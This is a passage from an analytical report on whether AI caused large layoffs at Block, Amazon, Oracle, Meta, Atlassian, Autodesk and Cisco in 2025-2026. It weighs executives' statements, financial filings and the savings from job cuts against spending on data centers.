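The AI tools are the most obvious explanation for why the remaining engineers produced much more code. It is less certain how much useful work the increase represents. AI agents can split a task into many small changes, which raises the count and may lower the rate of incidents per change without delivering more to customers. The remaining employees may also have been working harder. Ahuja acknowledged that they would have to take on more work in the near term. The number of finished products, or the time needed to build comparable ones before and after, would be more convincing evidence, and Buzz is only one example.

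Critics also compared Block with Twitter, which Dorsey used to run. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and laid off about half of its 7,500 employees in a first round that November, according to Capital Brief. Marcelo P. Lima, an entrepreneur quoted by VentureBeat, put the total at 80 percent within five months. He said the product had improved afterwards without generative AI or coding agents, and concluded that Dorsey had let both companies become bloated.

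Twitter's survival shows that an online service can keep running without most of its staff, and without AI writing its code. Block's continued operation is therefore not evidence that AI replaced anyone. The comparison is less useful for judging growth. Whether Twitter's product improved is a matter of opinion, Fortune (2026) notes that Musk had to hire some people back, and Capital Brief describes a sluggish business burdened by too much debt from the takeover. Block was growing quickly and had to satisfy financial regulators. A growing payments company that made a similar cut before coding agents existed would be a much better comparison.

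The most useful evidence about what Block would have done without AI is a plan from earlier the same month. On February 7, Bloomberg reported that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews, as part of a wider overhaul of the business. Up to 10 percent of the workforce was at risk. Block had fewer than 11,000 employees in late November, according to Fortune (2026), so the plan covered at most about 1,100 people. Less than three weeks later, the company was cutting more than 4,000 jobs.

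If Block would have carried out all of that plan and nothing more had there been no AI, about a quarter of the February cut would have happened anyway. AI would be a cause of the other three-quarters, or around 3,000 jobs. This estimate is rough because the smaller plan may itself have relied on AI, and Dorsey may already have been preparing a larger one. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. AI may therefore also have given Dorsey a reason investors would welcome for a deep cut he already wanted.

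Even so, the sudden change in size fits Dorsey's account that executives tried new tools and revised their estimate of how many people they needed. It doesn't fit the theory that Block just credited AI for a cut it had already planned. AI probably determined the size and timing of most of the cut, but in February it could do the work of only some of the people who left. Overhiring made the cut less risky, because a company with spare staff could overestimate its tools and still keep its services running.

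## Amazon: 30,000 cuts and changing explanations

Unlike Block's chief executive, who attributed a large cut to AI, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mostly declined to do so. He had predicted in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's office workforce. Amazon then eliminated about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, but Jassy said AI was not really the reason.

Jassy made the prediction in a message to staff that Amazon published on June 17, 2025. He wrote that the company would need fewer people in some of its current jobs and more in others. The net effect was hard to know, he wrote, but over the next few years "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce". The message announced no layoffs. If the prediction explains the later cuts, Amazon made them in anticipation of needing fewer people.

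Fortune (2025) reported the message as a warning that generative AI threatened employees' jobs. Six weeks later, Jassy told investors that AI would make those jobs more enjoyable. *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to ‘embrace’ AI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes this change of tone.

### The October cut and the word "culture"

On October 28, Amazon (2025) told staff that it would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles, or 4 percent of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, wrote that the company was reducing bureaucracy, removing layers of management and "shifting resources to ensure we're investing in our biggest bets". She mentioned AI further down, to explain why Amazon would cut jobs when it was doing well. AI was letting companies innovate much faster, she wrote, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly".

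That is an argument about competition, and none of the five explanations quite covers it. Amazon could want fewer managers approving each decision even if AI never does a manager's work. AI would still count as a cause under the counterfactual test if Amazon removed those layers of management only because AI had raised the pace.

Some of the press went further than Galetti had. Computer Weekly's *Amazon links planned mass layoff to AI* (2025) reported that she had said Amazon's AI investments prompted and enabled the layoffs, but she did not write that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) presented the cut as an early look at AI's effect on workforces, but also reported that Amazon was correcting for pandemic overhiring and trying to limit costs.

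Two days after the memo, on Amazon's earnings call, the analyst Mark Mahaney asked whether AI was making the company efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy replied that the cut was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and said the reason was culture (Amazon, 2025).

Fortune (2025) took this to mean a poor cultural fit "and nothing else". But in his full answer, Jassy said Amazon had grown so fast for several years that it ended up with many more people and layers, which slowed decisions and weakened the authority of the employees doing the actual work. He then wondered whether being lean and quick had ever been so important, "with the technology transformation happening right now". In the same answer, he denied that AI had driven the cut and gave AI as a reason for urgency. His words "not right now" were also consistent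 with his June forecast.

### January 2026 and the smaller rounds that followed

On January 28, Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 more job cuts. Galetti again wrote about layers and bureaucracy, but this time did not mention AI. She said some teams had finished reorganizing in October and others not until January, which makes the two rounds parts of one program. She also said Amazon did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months.

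In an interview quoted in OPB's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026), Jassy complained of employees holding "the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting". He said Amazon was not replacing laid-off workers with AI. Two senior employees, speaking anonymously, said managers now expected people to use AI to cover the extra work when their teams shrank. Both accounts could be true. AI may have helped Amazon cope with cuts it made for other reasons. But if managers counted on that help when they decided how many people to dismiss, the cuts were made partly in anticipation of what AI would do.

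According to *Amazon’s 16,000 Corporate Layoffs Put AI Rationale Under Scrutiny*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, Amazon said AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the reductions. If that summary is accurate, the company may have conceded that AI was the reason for at least a few of them.

The later rounds in 2026 were much smaller:

- In July Amazon cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its artificial general intelligence division, which builds large AI models. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was "sharpening our focus".
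- In August it laid off 121 people in Washington state. Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*, reports that they ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president.
- In October it cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs, according to Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). Customer service, seller support and retail engineering were among the teams affected, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*.
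- On December 1 it cut fewer than 1,000 more across Kindle, books, human resources and its business-supplies store, according to Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*. James (2026), in *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*, gives a figure of about 300.

Amazon's statements about the last two rounds of layoffs are nearly identical. In December, spokesman Brad Glasser said the company had "adjusted parts of our teams" because the new structure would help it deliver on its priorities, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). The October statement, which appears in Chinese in IT之家's *亚马逊零售部门裁员数百人，发言人回应称做出了艰难决定* (2026), gives the same reason. Because Amazon used the same explanation for customer service in October and Kindle in December, it explains little about either round. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms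 Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) notes that Amazon has not said AI directly caused the December cuts.

It is easier to suspect that AI had already taken over the work of those laid off in the October 2026 round than in the other rounds. Jassy wrote in June 2025 that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI. But Amazon hasn't disclosed how many of the lost jobs were in customer service, or who or what now does that work.

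The table sets Amazon's main statements against the five explanations.

| Date | Amazon's statement | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI will reduce the corporate workforce in the next few years | Anticipatory cut |
| October 28, 2025 | Fewer layers, money and people for the "biggest bets", a leaner company because of AI | Reallocation, or competition sped up by AI |
| October 30, 2025 | Culture, and not really AI or finances | None, though AI adds urgency |
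| January 2026 | Fewer layers and less bureaucracy | None |
| July 2026 | Sharper focus within the AI division | Reallocation |
| October and December 2026 | Better team structure | None |

### Managers or engineers?

The mix of jobs cut suggests that Amazon was removing more than layers of management. Fortune reported that the October 2025 cut mostly affected middle managers, but CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* lists principal designers, applied scientists and software engineers among those who lost their jobs. An earlier GeekWire report, which Schlosser links to, found that more than half of nearly 2,200 cuts in Washington state were in core product and engineering roles. Some of the people in these technical roles may have managed other engineers.

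Programming is also work that AI tools do comparatively well, so cuts among engineers fit Jassy's June forecast. They are also consistent with overhiring, since Amazon's workforce doubled during the pandemic, according to Fortune (2025).

There is good evidence that Amazon would have cut many of these jobs without AI. Jassy told the company to reduce its management layers nearly a year before the October cut, according to the trade news site CIO Dive (2025), and well before he predicted that AI would shrink the workforce. Amazon had also made large cuts under Jassy before. CRN counts 57,000 corporate layoffs since he became chief executive in 2021, so about 27,000 came before October 2025.

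Amazon was also still recruiting beginners. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* is an interview with Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. The 11,000 include junior employees as well as interns. This hiring is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already taken over most junior work, although many interns stay only a few months and hiring them doesn't mean that total headcount is growing.

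The evidence suggests that Amazon had started the reorganization for ordinary reasons and that AI probably made it larger or more urgent. No public evidence shows that AI had already taken over the work in a large share of the 30,000 jobs cut.

### Did the cuts pay for data centers?

Many analysts think AI's main role was financial, with Amazon cutting staff to free money for data centers. Fortune introduced the October cut alongside the company's rising AI spending, and OPB raised the possibility that Amazon was cutting technical staff to pay for data centers.

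The pressure on Amazon's cash grew. The company spent $128 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that in February 2026, the month after the second large cut, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, and that it raised the figure to $220 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and buying property and equipment, went from an inflow of $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025 to an outflow of $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026. It attributed the change mainly to investment in AI.

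The inflow had not yet disappeared when Amazon announced the October 2025 cut, which supports Jassy's remark that finances were not really behind it. But on the same earnings call, Amazon told investors that capital expenditure would increase again in 2026, so managers knew larger bills were coming.

At $250,000 a job, the round figure used earlier for illustration, cutting 30,000 jobs would save only enough to cover about 12 days of Amazon's capital expenditure in 2026. The company was also raising plenty of money from its own operations, which generated $168.3 billion in the year to September, up 29 percent. Jassy told analysts in October 2026 that Amazon could fund its plans, and the company expected to spend significantly more in 2027 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

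Payroll cuts may have mattered more for reported profit. A salary reduces profit in the year the company pays it, while the cost of a data center reduces profit gradually, as depreciation. Amazon told investors in October 2025 that depreciation on new data centers was affecting its margins, and a smaller payroll would offset some of that effect.

A year later Amazon's operating margin reached 13.9 percent, its highest ever, but most of the improvement did not come from the job cuts. Quarterly operating income rose by $10.7 billion from a year earlier, including $6.4 billion from AWS. Using the same illustrative salary figure, the job cuts would have saved less than $2 billion a quarter. Severance costs had lowered operating income in the 2025 quarter, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, so the comparison also overstates the improvement.

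The accounts are therefore consistent with reallocation but don't establish it. Galetti gave better evidence when she wrote that Amazon was shifting resources and would be "reducing in some areas and hiring in others". That would reallocate positions as much as money, which may be why Jassy could say the cut was not financially driven. But Galetti didn't identify the "biggest bets" as AI, and Amazon was also investing in groceries, satellites and self-driving taxis.

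### Reasons to play AI down

Amazon may have done the reverse of relabeling, by describing cuts in which AI played some part as a matter of layers and culture.

Morale is one possible motive, because an employer that credits AI with eliminating 30,000 jobs is telling the remaining staff that theirs may be next. Jassy had asked those employees to experiment with AI whenever they could and help find ways to "get more done with scrappier teams". People who expect to lose their jobs to a tool have little reason to show their managers how well it works. Morale can't have outweighed everything else in June 2025, when Jassy gave staff his forecast. But Lichtenberg writes that the forecast sent shockwaves through the jobs market, and Jassy may have become more careful as a result.

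Naming AI as the cause of layoffs also carries political and legal risks. Politicians who want to tax or restrict AI could cite the layoffs. Dismissed employees could use the company's statements in a lawsuit. A public claim could also contradict what the company tells a state such as New York, which asks employers about automation when they file layoff notices. A vague statement about team structure avoids most of these problems. Any large employer would have the same reasons to be vague, and no public document shows that they influenced Amazon's wording.

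Investors give a company the opposite incentive, and Amazon's was unusually strong because AWS sells AI to other businesses. Claiming that AI let Amazon run with 30,000 fewer people would have been good advertising. Jassy could easily have made that claim to investors when he answered Mahaney's question, but he didn't, so AI-washing is an unlikely description of the October cut. He may not have needed the boost, since AWS revenue had just grown 20 percent and Amazon's shares rose 13 percent in after-hours trading, according to Gizmodo. His denial isn't conclusive, because employees would hear it too.

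This kind of reticence affects the national figures. Challenger recorded 12,304 AI-attributed cuts in January and February 2026, so it can't have counted all 16,000 of Amazon's January cuts. Its AI-attributed total for October 2025, about 31,000, was large enough to include Amazon's 14,000 cuts that month. If it did include them, Challenger listed two halves of the same reorganization under different reasons, probably because Galetti wrote a paragraph about AI in October but not in January.

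## Oracle and Meta: cutting staff while paying for data centers

Oracle and Meta came closer than Amazon to saying plainly that they were cutting jobs to pay for AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told employees in April 2026 that a layoff would help offset its investments. Oracle, which sells business software and rents out computing power, named AI in its annual report as one cause of its job cuts.

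### How many jobs Oracle cut, and why

Oracle had about 162,000 employees at the end of May 2025 and 141,000 a year later, a drop of 13 percent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026). The Financial Times figure of 21,000 job cuts matches this difference, which isn't a count of layoffs because hiring, resignations and retirements also change the number of employees.

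Press reports in March estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 people received a dismissal email from Oracle, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*. TradingPlatforms counted about 25,000 layoffs by early August, which is compatible with the smaller drop of 21,000 in headcount. Oracle may have hired about 4,000 more people than left for other reasons, or some of the dismissed employees may have left after May.

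Oracle had planned a restructuring before the March layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported on March 9 that the company had disclosed the plan, which would cost up to $1.6 billion, a quarter earlier. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed in June, gave a higher estimate of $2.1 billion. Oracle had recorded $1.8 billion of that by the end of May, or about $86,000 for each of the 21,000 jobs.

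In its annual report, Oracle lists ordinary reasons for changing its workforce, such as acquisitions, performance problems and new strategies, then adds that AI technologies "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". Although this statement appears among the risk factors, where companies tend to mention anything that could go wrong, it describes something that had already happened, and investors can sue over false statements in such a filing. The statement is good evidence that Oracle's managers believe AI has reduced their need for some employees, though they didn't say how many.

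Oracle also described something close to reallocation. It wrote that most of the plan supported its emphasis on cloud products, and that investing in those products, including cloud infrastructure, offset some of the savings.

"Lindsay", a pseudonym for a strategist who had worked at Oracle for more than a decade, learned by email that she had lost her job. She told the Financial Times, in the article republished by The Irish Times, that Oracle had pressured staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would ultimately replace them.

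Lindsay is a good witness to the pressure because she experienced it. She is less well placed to know whether AI took over her work after she left, and employers also push people to use AI just to get more done. She is in a legal dispute with Oracle, which gives her a reason to portray the company badly. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper. Her account supports the sentence in the annual report, but it can't show how many of the 21,000 jobs were lost for the same reason.

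Oracle's $28.3 billion purchase of the medical records company Cerner may also explain part of the cut. Oracle Health, the division built on Cerner, lost an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 employees, more than any other division, according to The Next Web. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, judged that Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI systems), but also said Oracle might be returning to a suitable size after the purchase.

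Oracle's earlier restructuring gives a rough idea of how much it might have cut anyway. That plan, which Oracle linked to acquisitions and not to AI, cost $432 million in fiscal 2024 and $314 million in fiscal 2025, an average of about $370 million a year. At that pace, Oracle would have made about a fifth of the 2026 cuts. This estimate assumes that severance per person was similar and that Oracle had not been putting off a larger reduction at Cerner.

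### How Oracle pays for its data centers

Oracle's capital expenditure rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in May, mainly because it was building data centers. The business generated $32 billion in cash in fiscal 2026, so free cash flow was negative $23.7 billion, compared with negative $0.4 billion a year earlier.

Oracle mostly borrowed to cover the gap. It issued $43 billion of bonds during the year, some of which are not due until 2066, and raised another $5 billion by selling preferred stock. Its total borrowings rose from $92.9 billion to $130.1 billion. It had also signed $260 billion of leases, nearly all for data centers, that run for 15 to 19 years. These leases don't appear on its balance sheet because they have not yet begun.

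Oracle's customers pay for part of the equipment. Oracle (2026) told investors in June that customers had prepaid for, or were supplying, $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts. For the three months to the end of August, Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of cash from operations, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion, which suggests some customers had paid well ahead. Free cash flow was still negative, at -$5 billion, and Oracle sold $20 billion of new stock in the same quarter.

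Investors were uneasy about Oracle before the layoffs began. Its shares had fallen about 20 percent in 2026 by early March, when Fortune reported on its heavy borrowing and negative free cash flow. On February 2, Capacity (2026) had reported that TD Cowen, an investment bank, suggested Oracle might cut up to 30,000 jobs to help fund its data centers. The bank estimated that Oracle's contract to supply OpenAI with computing power could require $156 billion of capital spending, and that the layoffs could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash. The forecast shows that a financial motive was apparent before the layoffs, although it can't establish what Oracle's managers intended.

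### Meta's two rounds of cuts

In January 2026 Meta cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division, which develops virtual-reality products, as it shifted money from those products to AI devices. Nothing suggests that AI had taken over the employees' work.

Meta announced the larger cut on April 23, when Janelle Gale, its head of human resources, told staff that the company would lay off about 10 percent of them, some 8,000 people, on May 20 and close 6,000 open positions. She wrote that the cuts were meant to help Meta run more efficiently and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). A Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo. Gale had wanted to settle more details before the announcement, but the news had leaked, according to the memo text in Business Today's *Letting go of meaningful contributors* (2026).

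That sentence didn't mention AI, though Fortune (2026) interpreted it as a reference to AI spending. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more explicit a week later. He told employees that the company's two main costs were people and computing infrastructure, and that investing more in one meant "we have less capital to basically allocate to the other". The Wall Street Journal reported the remark. It also appears in an article reposted in *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!*, a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc.

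Few executives have described reallocation so directly. But the day before, Zuckerberg had also told investors that one or two people were now building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months. If that is widely true at Meta, the company needs fewer engineers for the same work, however much it spends on chips.

Overhiring may have contributed too. Meta nearly doubled its workforce between 2019 and the end of 2022, to 86,482, and cut it by 22 percent in 2023. The workforce had grown back to 77,986 by March 2026, and the spring layoffs reversed about three-quarters of that growth. Meta could easily have afforded to keep the employees, though, since it made a profit of roughly $60 billion in 2025, according to the Miami Herald.

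Meta's planned savings were small compared with its investments. The analyst Mark Mahaney estimated that the cuts would save $3 billion a year and expected Meta to reinvest the money. Six days after Gale's memo, Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion.

In April, Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 people, or 7 percent of its US workforce, according to The American Bazaar. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that headcount would fall as the company changed how it operated to increase "our pace and agility". Reporters mentioned the offer alongside Microsoft's spending on data centers, but Hood's explanation is closer to Amazon's, which was about leaner teams, than to Meta's, which was about offsetting investments.

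### How payroll and data centers meet in the accounts

As at Amazon, layoffs can offset the effect of data center spending on profit even when they cover little of the cash spent. Suppose a company buys $6 billion of servers that will last six years and cuts its payroll by $1 billion a year. In the first year, it has $5 billion less cash, but its profit doesn't change. The cost of the servers is spread over six years as depreciation of $1 billion a year, which the payroll savings cancel out.

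The same layoff therefore offsets one-sixth of the cash cost in the first year but all of that year's depreciation. So a layoff that saves little compared with a company's capital expenditure can still protect its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. The example leaves out electricity, interest, severance and any revenue from the servers.

Oracle also assumes that its servers last six years, and its annual depreciation charge nearly doubled in fiscal 2026, from $3.9 billion to $7.6 billion. The margin in its cloud and software business fell from 63 to 59 percent, mainly because of higher infrastructure costs. At the end of May, Oracle had another $40 billion of equipment and building work not yet in use. Spread over six years, that would add as much as $6.7 billion a year in depreciation.

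### Are the savings large enough to matter?

The table again uses $250,000 a year for each job, including benefits and stock, and assumes nobody replaces the people who leave. It leaves out severance.

| | Jobs | Yearly savings | Yearly investment | Savings as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 21,000 | $5.3 billion | $55.7 billion (fiscal 2026) | 9% |
| Meta, spring cut | 8,000 | $2 billion | $135 billion (middle of April forecast) | 1.5% |
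| Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft | 50,000 | $12.5 billion | over $800 billion, including Alphabet | under 2% |

For Oracle, $250,000 per job is probably too high. Its operating expenses in fiscal 2026 were about $33 billion, excluding depreciation, leases, restructuring and the write-down of acquired assets. That is less than $220,000 per employee, even though it still includes electricity and outside contractors. About two-thirds of Oracle's staff work outside the United States, often in countries where it hires because salaries are lower. If the employees it dismissed cost no more than average, cutting 21,000 jobs would save at most $4.6 billion a year. TD Cowen's estimate of $8 billion to $10 billion implies at least $267,000 per job, even if Oracle cut 30,000. That looks too high unless the company mainly laid off expensive employees.

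Even at $250,000 a job, the savings are far too small to fund the build-out. Oracle would need six years to save about $28 billion, half of what it invested in fiscal 2026 alone. The savings recur every year, while a company buys a server once, but Oracle expects its capital expenditure to keep rising. If the spending recurs as well, the savings never become a larger share of it.

A better reply is that the savings ease the pressure on cash and profits that worries investors. Savings of $4.6 billion would have covered about a fifth of Oracle's $23.7 billion cash shortfall, or matched its interest bill for the year.

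Meta had less cash to spare than its profits suggest. By the end of April, analysts expected its free cash flow to fall from $44 billion in 2025 to $2.3 billion in 2026. Mahaney estimated that the layoffs would save $3 billion a year, which is more than the free cash flow expected for 2026, but Meta would save less that year because the layoffs came in late May and it had to pay severance.

Oracle's latest results fit this reply. In the quarter that ended in August, its operating income was about $2.4 billion higher than a year earlier. If its workforce was still 21,000 smaller, lower payroll could account for nearly half of that increase. Growth in cloud revenue would have to explain most of the rest.

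Oracle still had other options. It paid $5.8 billion in dividends in fiscal 2026, more than the layoffs would save in a year, and raised the dividend on each common share from $1.70 to $2.00. Its managers could have suspended the dividend and kept the 21,000 jobs, though this would probably have upset shareholders just before Oracle asked them for money. Spending on AI put pressure on Oracle's finances, and its managers chose layoffs as part of their response.

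### Does reallocation count as AI causing the cut?

Under the counterfactual test, AI caused a layoff made to pay for data centers if the company would otherwise have kept the employees. Meta probably would have kept many of them, since it was highly profitable, analysts expected its revenue to grow 25 percent in 2026, and its chief executive described the choice as one between people and computing. Oracle's earlier restructuring was slower, which suggests that most of its cut also depended on AI, through either the cost of data centers or tools that reduced the need for staff, though the public record doesn't separate the two.

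AI is still a cause of these layoffs, even though any equally expensive project would have squeezed payroll in the same way. If a family sells its car to pay for a new roof, the roof is the reason for the sale, although a hospital bill could have had the same effect.

Skeptics are right that layoffs at a company paying for data centers are poor evidence of what AI can do. Oracle is building data centers to rent computing power to customers such as OpenAI. The chips in them don't do the work of the people who left Oracle Health, and Oracle would have to pay for those chips even if AI were useless to its own staff.

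Workers at these companies could also lose their jobs if demand for AI disappoints, regardless of how capable AI becomes. Oracle would still owe rent on its data centers for 15 years or more, and it warned in its annual report that it could end up with excess space and no matching revenue. Payroll would then be one of the few large costs it could cut quickly.

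## Atlassian, Autodesk and Cisco: shifting money to AI under investor pressure

Oracle and Meta cut staff while facing enormous bills for data centers. Most software companies had no such bills, but their investors feared that AI agents could make many of the industry's products obsolete. These fears caused software shares to fall sharply in early 2026, as The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) reports. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service" (SaaS), the business of renting out programs online.

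Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, is typical of the companies caught up in the sell-off. Its shares had dropped 42 percent in a year by March, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Watch These 4 Companies, Their Shares Could Rip Higher* (2026) said AI could probably replicate its business easily. But Docusign had already cut 440 sales and marketing jobs in 2024, so the sell-off can't explain every layoff at these companies.

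A company's shares can lose half their value before it loses any customers. Suppose investors expect a software company to earn $100 million a year forever, and they want a return of 10 percent a year. They would value the company at $1 billion. If they then decide that all its customers will switch to AI after seven years, they would value it at about $490 million, although this year's sales haven't changed.

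People can lose their jobs when demand for their company's products falls, even if AI can't do their work. In 2026 some managers cut jobs because investors expected demand to fall, even though sales were still growing.

A low share price also makes it more expensive to pay staff in stock, as many software companies do. To give an engineer $100,000 of shares, a company has to issue 1,000 shares at $100 each, but 2,000 at $50. Existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, which gives them another reason to want fewer employees.

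### Atlassian: rising sales and a falling share price

The Australian company Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which teams use to plan work and share documents. Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026) reports that investors worried AI would reduce demand for such tools. By March 11, Atlassian's shares had lost more than half their value since January. That day, the chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, announced that the company would cut about 1,600 jobs, or 10 percent of its staff.

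Atlassian (2026) told employees it was cutting jobs to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and to strengthen its finances. The savings were therefore meant to pay for selling to large organizations as well as for AI. Cannon-Brookes also wrote that the bar for software companies, including on growth and profitability, "has gone up", but he did not mention the share price.

Atlassian's cloud revenue had grown more than 25 percent in the latest quarter, faster than before, and the value of signed contracts it had not yet recorded as revenue was up more than 40 percent. Customers were not leaving, so any loss of demand was still a forecast. If Atlassian cut jobs because its investors believed that forecast, AI was a cause of the layoffs even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

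Cannon-Brookes wrote that Atlassian's approach was not "AI replaces people", but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI did not change the skills the company needed or "the number of roles required in certain areas". He did not identify those areas or say which departments lost people. The company had tried to keep graduates, strong performers and people with transferable skills. Its effort to keep graduates would be surprising if AI were mainly taking over junior work there.

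If each job cost $250,000 a year, the round figure used earlier, Atlassian would save $400 million a year. It expected one-time charges of $225 million to $236 million for the layoffs and office reductions, according to a news report on LexisNexis, so the savings would cover those charges in about seven months. Atlassian isn't building its own data centers, so the money left over could fund a lot of software development. That makes reallocation a more plausible explanation at Atlassian than at Amazon, where the savings were tiny compared with the spending on AI.

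### Autodesk: a sales overhaul

Accounts of AI layoffs often group Atlassian with Autodesk, which makes design software for architects and engineers. On January 22, Autodesk said it would cut about 1,000 jobs, or 7 percent of its workforce. The Financial Times article in The Irish Times describes the company as redirecting investment toward AI.

Autodesk's own explanation gives AI a smaller part. In *Organizational update to our employees* (2026), its chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, listed three reasons "in priority order". The first was to finish overhauling how Autodesk sells its products, part of a two-year program it had described to staff the year before. The second was to invest in AI and its cloud products, and the third was to change corporate departments. Most of the lost jobs were in customer-facing sales teams. Anagnost wrote that the changes were not driven by "the external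 environment or an effort to replace people with AI".

Autodesk told regulators that it would reinvest only part of the savings. Schnitger Corp's *Autodesk to RIF 7% of staff* (2026) quotes the filing and notes that the filing does not list replacing workers with AI as a reason. The company expected to spend $135 million to $160 million on the restructuring and finish it by the end of January 2027, according to a summary accompanying Autodesk's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

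Autodesk would probably have made most of this cut without AI, because it was completing a plan it had already begun. Anagnost's denial that outside pressure influenced the cut isn't decisive, since a company in a sell-off has reason to deny it. But the cuts to sales jobs fit his account. Counting all 1,000 job cuts as AI layoffs attributes them to a different cause than Autodesk did.

### Cisco: job cuts with record revenue

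Cisco makes networking equipment, and AI has increased demand for it. On May 13 the company reported record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion, up 12 percent from a year earlier. It expected the largest cloud companies to order about $9 billion of AI infrastructure from it during its fiscal year. The same day, it announced it would cut fewer than 4,000 jobs, less than 5 percent of its workforce.

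Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, wrote in the company's notice that successful companies would "continuously shift investment" to where demand was strongest. Cisco was investing in chips, optical equipment, security and its employees' use of AI. Robbins did not say which roles would go, leaving managers to tell the people affected. CRN's *Cisco To Cut Nearly 4,000 Jobs In Restructuring Push Around AI, Security* reports that he told analysts the plan was meant "to reallocate resources".

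Cisco's finance chief, Mark Patterson, said the layoffs were "really not a savings-driven restructure", CFO Dive reports. The figures are consistent with that. Cisco expected charges of up to $1 billion. If each job costs $250,000 a year, cutting 4,000 jobs would save about $1 billion a year, so the first year's savings would roughly cover those charges.

Cisco seems to have cut jobs more to reallocate positions than to raise cash. AI orders made some of its businesses more attractive to invest in, so AI probably caused part of the cut. But Cisco also had reasons unrelated to AI to expand its security business, and people outside the company can't tell how much of the cut AI caused because they don't know which jobs were eliminated.

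### Do executives name AI to please investors?

None of these three companies said AI had already taken over the dismissed employees' work, but all three connected their layoffs with investment in AI. Skeptics suspect companies do this for the benefit of shareholders. Carl-Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist who doubted that these firms were automating much work, believes many of the cuts were an attempt to "impress" investors. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School told CFO Brew in November (*‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*) that some of the announcements were just spin, calling them "the kind of thing investors want to hear."

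The argument for widespread relabeling has two premises:

1. Investors reward companies that present job cuts as part of a move to AI.
2. Executives know this.

The conclusion that executives name AI whatever the real cause of the cut also holds only if the reward outweighs any harm that naming AI does to the company.

Jason Schloetzer, who teaches at Georgetown University's business school, told Quartz (2026) that citing AI as the reason for layoffs is attractive because it makes an executive look like "a visionary instead of someone cleaning up their own mess". He said the explanation is also hard to disprove because AI's effects are complex.

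The conclusion is too broad. If executives blamed AI for layoffs regardless of the cause, most layoffs would be attributed to it. Employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January 2026 and explicitly attributed only about 7,600 of them, or 7 percent, to AI. Some cuts had a more obvious cause, such as the 30,000 at the delivery company UPS, which was giving up business from Amazon. The argument is stronger for technology companies, whose investors are more likely to believe that AI explains the cuts.

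Naming AI as the reason for layoffs also has drawbacks, which were growing by the summer. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) cites an August poll by CBS News and YouGov in which 61 percent of US adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21 percent expected more. Executives were changing how they talked about AI and layoffs, and this caution may partly explain the drop in cuts attributed to AI after July.

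### How share prices reacted

Some companies' shares rose sharply. Cisco's gained 17 percent in after-hours trading, according to IANS's *Global Tech Layoffs Hit 1.63 Lakh in 2026* (2026), or roughly 20 percent, according to KTVU's *Cisco to cut thousands of jobs*. Block's shares had jumped in February. Atlassian's rose less, by nearly 2 percent in extended trading, according to Ekpotu's *More Tech Layoffs* (2026). IANS also reports gains for two software companies, Monday.com, which rose 2.3 percent, and ServiceNow, which rose about 9 percent over the following week. It quotes Stanislava Savisheva, an analyst at the website TradingPlatforms, as saying that investors now see mass layoffs as "a sign of discipline" if the company is turning to AI.

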